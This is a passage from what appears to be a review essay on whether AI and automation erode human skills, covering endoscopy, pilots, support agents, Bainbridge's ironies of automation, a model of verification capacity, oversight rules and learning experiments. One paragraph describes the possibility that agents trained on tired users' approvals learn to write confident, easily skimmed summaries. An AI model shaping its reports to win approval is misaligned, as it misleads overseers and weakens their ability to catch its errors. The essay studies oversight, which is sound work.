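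One study found a fall in adenoma detection and two did not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. AI may well make some endoscopists less careful on days when it is off, but there is no good evidence yet that it leaves them less able to find adenomas once they stop using it.

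### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, then with less and less of it. At one stage they flew by hand but followed the computer's steering instructions, and at the last they had to work out what to do from the basic instruments. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the results reports how often they strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

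The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the plane. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation has to build and keep updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Code review seems closer to this than to handling the controls, because a reviewer also has to keep track of a system that is only partly visible.

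Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that automation causes pilots to lose these cognitive skills. The experiment cannot show that, because it did not test the pilots before they had spent years with automation or compare them with pilots who had not. Navigating without a map may be harder than holding a course, even for someone in practice. One hint that automation contributed is that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. But people who are generally inattentive might both let their minds wander more and do worse on the tasks.

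Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. This makes sense, since a pilot can accumulate thousands of hours while the autopilot does most of the flying. It also suggests that a long career does little to keep manual skills from declining. The study compared different pilots, so some of those with more recent practice may have been better for other reasons, such as enjoying flying by hand and doing it whenever they can.

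Both studies can be right about whether manual control fades, even though their findings seem to conflict. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise without making one. Manual control can therefore depend on practice and still remain good enough for safety.

### Employees who kept what they had learned

The best evidence that people can keep what they learn from an AI assistant comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company while the company gradually introduced an assistant. The assistant read each chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

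Technical faults sometimes stopped the assistant from working, which let the researchers measure how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If following the suggestions had made agents dependent, one would expect those who followed them more closely to have gained less.

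The agents probably learned because the assistant gave them good examples to copy. It was trained on conversations in which the company's best agents solved similar problems, and a new agent who reads a good reply many times can remember it. The agents also still dealt with every customer themselves, so they kept practising. This fits the argument in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) that working with AI need not erode skill if the person still does the part of the work that builds it.

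The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists also kept doing the whole job, but their gains did not clearly last. The difference may be due to what the AI showed each group. A service agent can reuse the answer in a suggested reply with the next customer, but a box around a polyp shows only where that polyp is and doesn't teach the doctor how to search the next patient's bowel.

The support study measured performance during outages mainly by speed, and faster chats are not always better. The outages were short, so they don't show how the agents would have done after six months without the assistant. Most of the improvement was among agents who had little skill to lose. The study is good evidence that AI help doesn't always prevent learning, but it provides little evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have.

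Workers who hand over a whole task seem to fare worse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the support agents, they had not done this work themselves for years.

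### Surveys

Many clinicians worry that AI will erode skills. In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States for Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells information services to clinicians. The company's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of physicians had at least mild concerns about skill loss. In the same survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about the skills of students and residents, but only 28% were as concerned about their own.

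That difference could be justified, because beginners have more to learn and so more to miss, or it could be ordinary overconfidence. The survey does not show which, because it measures worry, and people can worry about a skill that is intact or feel confident about one that has faded. News of the Polish study may also have caused part of the concern, since it came out some months before these surveys.

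People have trouble noticing their own loss of skill. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel and usually gets no sign of the mistake. The average endoscopist in the Polish study did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so a fall of six percentage points means finding adenomas in about two fewer patients over three months. Nobody would notice that without keeping records. Similarly, a programmer who approves a faulty change usually gets no sign of the mistake until the bug causes trouble.

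*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over about six months. About half used AI daily at the start, and nearly everyone did by the last survey. Participants were also asked to solve four maths problems, and those who used ChatGPT were asked whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were right, but the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher, and fewer said they could prove it.

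This is useful evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't show that anyone got worse at checking. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all the same people, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The study had no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether participants could check an answer, and suggest giving people faulty AI solutions to see whether they find the errors. Without such a test, a fall in confidence could mean that people were losing the skill, or that they had become more realistic about their ability.

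### Separating lost skill from other causes

Unlike the short experiments, the field studies follow people with years of training, who use a tool for months and whose mistakes can hurt someone. The Norwegian trial took the AI away from working experts, but it had no comparison group that kept it. Researchers in the field also control almost none of the other conditions. For example, if a screening programme stops and the waiting list gets shorter, the detection rate may fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

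Even with identical patients and workloads, a detection rate from routine work would combine doctors' ability with their actual performance. Stroke trials measure ability and actual performance separately. The Polish study measured only doctors' actual performance, and the simulator study measured only pilots' ability.

A better colonoscopy study would measure both doctors' detection rates in the clinic and their ability to recognise adenomas. Researchers could ask endoscopists to find as many known adenomas as they can in recorded colonoscopies, before the AI is introduced and again some months later. Different doctors could see the same recordings in a different order, so changes in the patients would not affect the scores. If the scores fell, the doctors would have become worse at recognising adenomas. If the scores held steady while detection in the clinic dropped, the cause would be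 effort, workload or the patients. Introducing the AI at randomly chosen times in different hospitals would help to separate its effects from those of national events such as the Polish suspension.

Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies would miss one important part of the skill, which is deciding where to point the camera. A doctor who has stopped looking behind the folds of the bowel could still score perfectly on someone else's video. The researchers would therefore also need to measure how long each doctor spends withdrawing the camera and how much of the lining it shows.

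## When the loss of a skill weakens human oversight

A decline in unassisted skill does the most harm when an organization relies on the same people to catch the machine's mistakes. Engineers had this problem in factories and power stations decades before AI assistants existed. A control system ran the plant, and a human operator watched it and took over if something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement undermines itself, because operators had kept their skills by running the plant themselves, and automation took away that practice.

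### The irony of automation

An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The expert's sense of timing fades without use, so after years of watching an automatic system, they may perform like a novice when they take over. Something is probably already wrong with the plant by then, so the job needs more skill than usual, and the operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

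Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall best what they use often, and that operators learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons without practice are a poor substitute. Former manual operators still monitored the automated plants of her day, but nobody could expect the next generation to have the same skills. She was worried about what is now called never-skilling, as well as deskilling.

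Some operators only have to watch for trouble and call for help, but even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic difficulty is that operators have to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

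She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have anything to do. It is hard to persuade a manager to pay for this training when the system hardly ever fails and the training costs keep growing.

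Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person sees plans, commands and results faster than they can read them, and after enough approvals stops paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

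That slogan covers two problems, fatigue and loss of skill. A reviewer who approves carelessly at the end of a long day may be fine the next morning, but one who can no longer find the bug needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence for the first problem but weaker evidence for the second, where they rely partly on people's own reports and on brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. The recordings show brain activity during AI use but don't measure what people can do afterwards. The proposed remedies treat the problems separately, with breaks and rotation for fatigue and regular work without AI to maintain skill. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, although either problem could cause a missed error.

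Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the AI worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a possibility and have not observed the whole feedback loop.

How much a faded skill matters also depends on what the overseer is supposed to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways that oversight can reduce harm. The overseer may take over when the AI stops working, detect its errors while it is working, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Taking over requires knowing the current situation, which even a highly skilled person may not know. Detecting errors depends more directly on skill, because the overseer has to recognise a wrong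 answer.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan (2026) turn Bainbridge's argument into a mathematical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They study verification capacity, the ability of people in an organization to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. In their example, a company's staff review software changes with the help of an automated analysis service. If the service goes down, or the software changes so much that the service no longer covers part of it, company policy says that experienced staff will do the checking.

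The model uses a standard measure from the study of perception, d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between how faulty and clean work look to a reviewer, in units of the random variation in those impressions. At a d′ of zero the reviewer is guessing. The square of d′ adds up across independent sources of evidence:

- d′² = baseline + human capability + checker

People reach the baseline of 0.25 without special training, and human capability is what training and practice add to it. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of clean changes, the share of errors they detect equals the area under a standard normal curve to the left of d′ − 1.645.

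Each extra unit of evidence usually helps less than the one before. If human capability rises from 2 to 3 with no checker, reviewers catch about 12 more of every 100 errors. With the weakest checker in the model, which contributes 2.25, they catch about 7 or 8 more. With the strongest, which contributes 16, they catch about one more of every 800 errors. The skill is still useful in an emergency, but with a checker that strong it makes almost no difference on an ordinary day. An organization that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore have its reviewers practice less.

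Gan and Gan calculate how much skill such an organization would keep after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Detection with checker | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
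| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and reviewers catch 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, they lose the 16 it contributed. d′² drops to 0.73 and d′ to 0.85, so they catch 21.5% of errors, while people with no special training would catch 12.6%. The organization starts retraining at once and most of the gap closes within ten periods, so the danger is greatest just after the failure.

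The organization in this model pays for all the harm its errors cause and foresees the loss of skill. It deliberately lets the skill fade, whereas in the threshold models of Huang and Vishnoi and others, people drift into dependence as they respond to results. On average, the organization's choice is right. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. But during failures alone, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the worst.

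To limit the harm in the worst case, an organization could require its reviewers to keep a minimum level of skill. Gan and Gan consider a rule that reviewers must always be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, the rule adds no cost because the organization already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15%, but they remain well below those with the intermediate checker. At least in this example, the organization keeps most of the benefit of a better checker under the rule.

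An organization that bears only part of the harm from its errors keeps less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears all of it catches 50%. Software companies often bear only part of the harm, because bugs mostly hurt their customers.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers behind these figures for illustration. They assume that capability fades by 15% per period and that the checker is down or unreliable a fifth of the time, in long stretches. That failure rate is high for a commercial service, though less so if it includes times when the work has moved beyond what the checker can handle. If failures were rarer, the organization would have even less reason to keep the skill, but it would also suffer less from lacking it.

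The conclusion also depends on human and machine being substitutes. Some tools make an expert more valuable, for example by showing evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, a better checker reduces the value of skill if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of clean work, or if people without special training catch at least half of the errors when they use the checker. Real tools may not follow the formula. A company could test this by measuring how well people with different levels of skill perform with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to d′² for the more skilled people, it is not a simple substitute for skill.

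### How large a reserve has to be

A company may plan to retrain its reviewers when the checker fails, but training takes time and errors continue in the meantime. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the company must already have. Suppose it needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of its capability each period, and starts training when the checker fails, but the training only begins to help four periods later. The reviewers must then make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have.

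| Capability at the start | First round | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

A company that starts with exactly what it needs falls short from the second round on. To still have the 1 it needs in the fourth round, after three losses of 10%, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. If training took eight rounds to help, it would have to start with 2.09.

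According to the detection formula, reviewers need a capability of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors without the checker, at the same 5% rate of false alarms. If they have exactly that capability when the checker fails, they catch only about 81% by the fourth round. To catch at least 90% throughout, they must start out catching about 96%.

This calculation depends only on how fast skill fades and how long training takes, not on whether AI caused any loss of skill. It is also a worst case in some respects. Reviewers who suddenly have to do all the checking get practice, which may stop the decline. Trainees may already be due to finish, or the checker may come back after one period. Reviewers can also flag more work as suspicious. In the example with the best checker, allowing false alarms on 20% of clean work instead of 5% raises detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it also leaves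 many more changes to examine or delay.

A company would have to measure these quantities for itself. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound work and testing reviewers without the checker. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, such a test can distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who catch 90%, but it can't detect the loss of skill over a single period. Measuring how fast skill fades requires longer intervals between tests, more cases or results pooled across many reviewers. None of the studies described here estimates that rate for code review, so the 10% is only a placeholder.

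### Rules that already require practice

Nuclear power and aviation set minimum practice requirements rather than letting each operator decide how much is enough. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a licensed reactor operator in the United States to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Gan and Gan write that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test each year and practises certain emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

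That was the rule in September 2026. It could change, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is rewriting its regulations, as it explains in *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order, from May 2025, called for final rules within 18 months.

A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers or cargo in the same type of aircraft. This rule keeps pilots familiar with the aircraft, but it does not necessarily exercise the mental skills that the pilots in Casner's simulator struggled with most. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, also encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

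Counting hours has a similar weakness. A reactor operator can spend a shift watching instruments that never move, and Bainbridge thought that kind of work would not preserve skill. The annual test and the simulated emergencies probably reveal a decline better, since they require the operator to do something difficult. Gan and Gan suggest that organizations using automated checkers adopt the same three elements: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the share of errors people must catch, not the hours they put in.

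### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law requiring human oversight of AI. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in some regulated products and certain uses listed in the law, such as remote biometric identification. An ordinary code-review assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match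 before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support. The organizations can largely decide how to do this.

Neither article mentions practice without the AI, unaided tests or what to do about an overseer whose skill has faded. One could argue that a person who can no longer recognise the system's errors has lost the "necessary competence", and that Article 26 therefore already requires organizations to maintain this skill. But the article gives no way to tell when someone has lost it. Making someone aware of automation bias also helps little if they cannot find the error even when they look for it.

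Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

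Companies that build or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", or understanding of AI. The same regulation weakened this duty too, and companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A person who understands how an AI system works can still be unable to spot a bad interpolation.

### Whether overseers need the old skills at all

All of this assumes that people oversee work better if they can do it themselves, but judging work may require different skills from producing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about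 approaches such as learning where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline answers. Grading tests by hand does not obviously teach people where an AI makes mistakes.

But even a person who knows where to look needs knowledge of the subject to recognise an undeserved point. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task but not how many errors they caught. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that producing work and judging it are linked, at least for beginners, since writing code without AI helped programmers most on questions about finding errors.

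A reasonable compromise is for people to practise judging work. Gan and Gan note that an organization can keep its ability to verify work without keeping every task through which people first acquired that ability. A senior programmer could spend an hour a week looking for planted bugs instead of writing all their code by hand. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which doctors who trained on simulators with deliberate practice learned specific skills better than doctors who had traditional clinical training. It is less clear whether a junior who has never written much code could become a good reviewer this way, because exercises may not cover the variety of problems found in real work.

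Machines may also take over the checking. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a simple program can verify every step. When the program accepts a proof that some code meets its specification, nobody needs to follow the reasoning, so practising that skill for the sake of safety would waste time. A proof checker is a better safeguard than a second AI reviewer, which may have learned the same mistakes as the first.

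But the proof covers only what is in the specification. In the interpolation example, a proof that the function correctly carried out its chosen method would have succeeded, because the specification left out the convention that made the method wrong. Formal proofs therefore shift the human work toward deciding what the code should do. Reviewers can lose some of their skill at following code line by line, but they need their knowledge of the field as much as before.

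Some AI work is already too difficult for most reviewers to judge. Even in ordinary code review, the best assistant tested by Yang, He and colleagues found most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Practice won't help a reviewer catch an error that no person could recognize. When human review can't catch the errors, an organization has to rely on other checks, limit what the AI can do, or not use it for that purpose.

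Still, a reviewer can be useful without being better than the AI, as long as they catch some of the errors it misses. A mediocre reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI can add more than an excellent one who makes the same mistakes. A company can test whether training helps reviewers catch these errors by planting some that the AI misses and comparing trained reviewers with people who have no special training. If the two groups do equally badly, the training isn't a safeguard against that kind of error, and the company should stop claiming that it is.

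Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions and are changing faster than people can adapt. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. This is a good reason to keep oversight for now, but not proof that the overseer must always be a person. If independent machine checks become good enough, the case for keeping any particular skill will weaken.

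### Which skills are worth keeping

No company can keep everyone in practice at every skill. The case for maintaining a skill is strong when the errors it helps people catch are serious, no independent check would catch them, the automated checker can fail, and people could not regain the skill in time. This reasoning holds only if trained people can catch the errors.

If an error is trivial or easy to undo, the company can fix it when it shows up. When an error could injure someone or destroy data, even a small chance that the checker fails may make practice worthwhile. Companies will rarely have seen enough such failures to estimate that chance well, but they can set a minimum standard for unaided detection without an estimate.

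An independent check could be a formal proof, a test on real equipment, or a specialist at another firm who can arrive before the next important decision. Stopping the work can serve the same purpose. Bainbridge thought a plant that could shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. A team that can delay a software release until the checker is working again needs a much smaller reserve than one that has to repair a hospital's system overnight.

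A checker can stop working, which everyone notices, or it can miss errors while it seems to be working. The reserve calculation starts only when people know that the checker has failed. To find silent failures, Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work for which someone has independently established the right answers. This testing requires people who can recognise the right answers.

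Retraining time matters because a skill that people can relearn in an afternoon, such as looking up the syntax of a programming language, needs no reserve. Learning the unwritten conventions of a bank's interest calculations may take years, and the people who know them may leave. If a mistake in those calculations would lead the bank to charge thousands of customers the wrong amount, and the same assistant writes the code and the tests, the skill of checking the calculations probably meets all four conditions. Checking the layout of the bank's web pages meets none of the four.

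These conditions apply to skills, not to whole jobs, and a few people who stay in practice may be enough. But the company has to count only those who have the particular skill. Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, more than doubled its list of reviewers. It added far fewer area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A software company could likewise have hundreds of reviewers but only two who would recognise the wrong interpolation method, and it would need to keep those two in practice and train a third.

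## Experiments that compare ways of helping

A company that wants its reviewers to keep a skill can have them work without the assistant for part of the week. It may also be able to change the assistant so that people get some practice while using it. In the fraction experiments, people who asked for hints did well, but they chose that kind of help themselves, so a proper test has to assign the kind of help at random.

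Designers can vary what help the assistant gives people, who decides when they get it, and what feedback people get on their use of the assistant. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but they have rarely changed only one thing at a time.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted toward the students' grades.

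During practice, some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had the same chatbot with extra instructions that made it a guided tutor.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control group, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% below the controls, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the controls. The chatbot group did not realise they had learned less, and the tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

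An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions the researchers gave GPT-4, which the students never saw. For the unrestricted chatbot, the researchers told GPT-4 to help the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer would usually get one. For the tutor, they told GPT-4 never to give the full solution. Before helping, it was to ask students what they had done so far and where they were stuck. It was then to give as little information as possible, adding more only if they still struggled. If a student produced the right answer unaided, GPT-4 was to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

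Teachers also wrote notes for each problem. In one problem, students have to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers wrote out the solution in steps, starting with the slope of 2/3, and suggested that the tutor first ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student says the slope is 2, the tutor should point out that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope directly.

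The tutor therefore differed from the chatbot both in having the correct answers and in withholding them from students. The first difference was large, because the unrestricted chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Perhaps the chatbot harmed students by teaching them mistakes.

Bastani and colleagues think that most of the harm came from students copying the chatbot's answers. There was no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot got wrong, which would be expected if they had learned faulty methods from it. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, but students who were reading the solutions would probably have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

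This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The published estimates roughly imply that the chatbot's errors could account for about a third of the loss on the exam, but they are so imprecise that the true share could be much smaller or larger. The cleanest test would use an unrestricted chatbot that is always right, and it would be easy to run now because newer models come close to that on school mathematics. These models might do more harm than GPT-4 did, because students who copy correct answers get full marks.

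Withholding answers also has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which students got around the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a member of the research staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website. Few employers would watch programmers that closely, so a code reviewer who doesn't want to answer the assistant's questions can paste the code into a different chatbot.

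### Chess players who could ask at any time

An assistant could instead give the answer only at certain moments. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested something like this in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). Members of chess clubs trained at home for 12 weeks on a platform built for the study.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the project, describes how participants played against a chess engine matched to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the platform alerted players that there was an optimal move without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. Players in one condition received only this help, while those in the other also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

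Over the 12 weeks, players without the button improved by 64% and players with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference remained in tests some weeks after the training ended. This result is therefore stronger evidence than most of the single-session experiments, which tested people minutes after they lost the assistant.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis describes how the gap arose. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the last. At first it helped them play the training games much better, but the players without it kept improving and eventually played them just as well.

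The players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut it from 64% to about 49%. Less practice can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest seems to come from what players did during the games. Most of the harm came from requests in positions that were hard but manageable for the player, and little came from requests in positions that were trivial or far too difficult. The players chose when to press the button, so this finding is less secure than the overall difference.

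The players had good reason to learn. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that all 216 had trained at a club for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150. Unlike the students in Turkey, they also knew that they were relying on the help too much. One told the researchers that using the button would not win games against humans later. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked training with no tips, the most popular option. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players lost as much as weaker ones.

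The experiment doesn't quite establish that letting learners decide when to get help is bad for them, though it is usually summarized that way. The button gave players a new kind of help as well as control over it, because only players with the button could see the best move before trying to find it. To separate the two effects, researchers could pair each player who has the button with one who doesn't, and show the second player the best move equally often, at times the platform chooses. If the second player learned just as little, the problem would be seeing answers early, whether or not players chose when to see them.

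Players without the button also saw many answers, but only after they had committed to a move. A code review assistant could similarly tell the reviewer that a change contains a serious bug, wait for the reviewer to say where, and then show its own finding. This would slow down the review, and the reviewer would get no practice at suspecting bugs in unflagged code. None of these experiments tested this approach with programmers.

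Letting learners control when they get help can sometimes benefit them. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments with 387 physics students. In one, students could ask for AI feedback whenever they liked, which raised the performance of high-achieving students by 0.38 standard deviations. The button in the chess study showed players exactly what they were trying to learn to find. The physics students may have received less complete help, or used it after trying on their own.

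### Telling people how they use the assistant

Another approach is to leave the answers available and try to change how often people ask for them. Maier and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in August 2026 with 704 British adults. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without help. The assistant normally gave only guidance, but it gave the complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked for it.

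After each practice problem, a language model gave some participants feedback based on their conversation with the assistant. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something they could watch for in their understanding. A bar also showed how much of the work they had done themselves, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never told participants how much help to ask for next.

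Other participants earned points that depended on how they solved each problem. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test score |
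|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 146 | | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared everyone who got feedback with everyone who had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). When the groups in the table are combined, test scores are about 66% with feedback and 60% without.

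The evidence is weaker than those ratios suggest. The researchers had specified one-sided tests in advance, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. With ordinary two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The change in behaviour was also small, about half a problem out of nine. Working through half a problem more seems unlikely to raise test scores by nearly six points, so the feedback may also have made people pay more attention to the method, or the estimate may be too high.

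About 38% of people with feedback alone asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as with the assistant alone. But after asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The feedback seems to have interrupted the habit of asking for full answers as it was forming.

Points reduced how often people used the assistant, but had no clear effect on how often they asked for full answers or on their test scores. This is a little surprising, since asking for guidance didn't lose people any points. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points gave people a reason to avoid the assistant without helping them judge which kinds of help would be useful. Points that people could exchange for money might have worked differently. The result is too uncertain to show that points have no effect on test scores,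 because the confidence interval includes both a substantial loss and a small gain.

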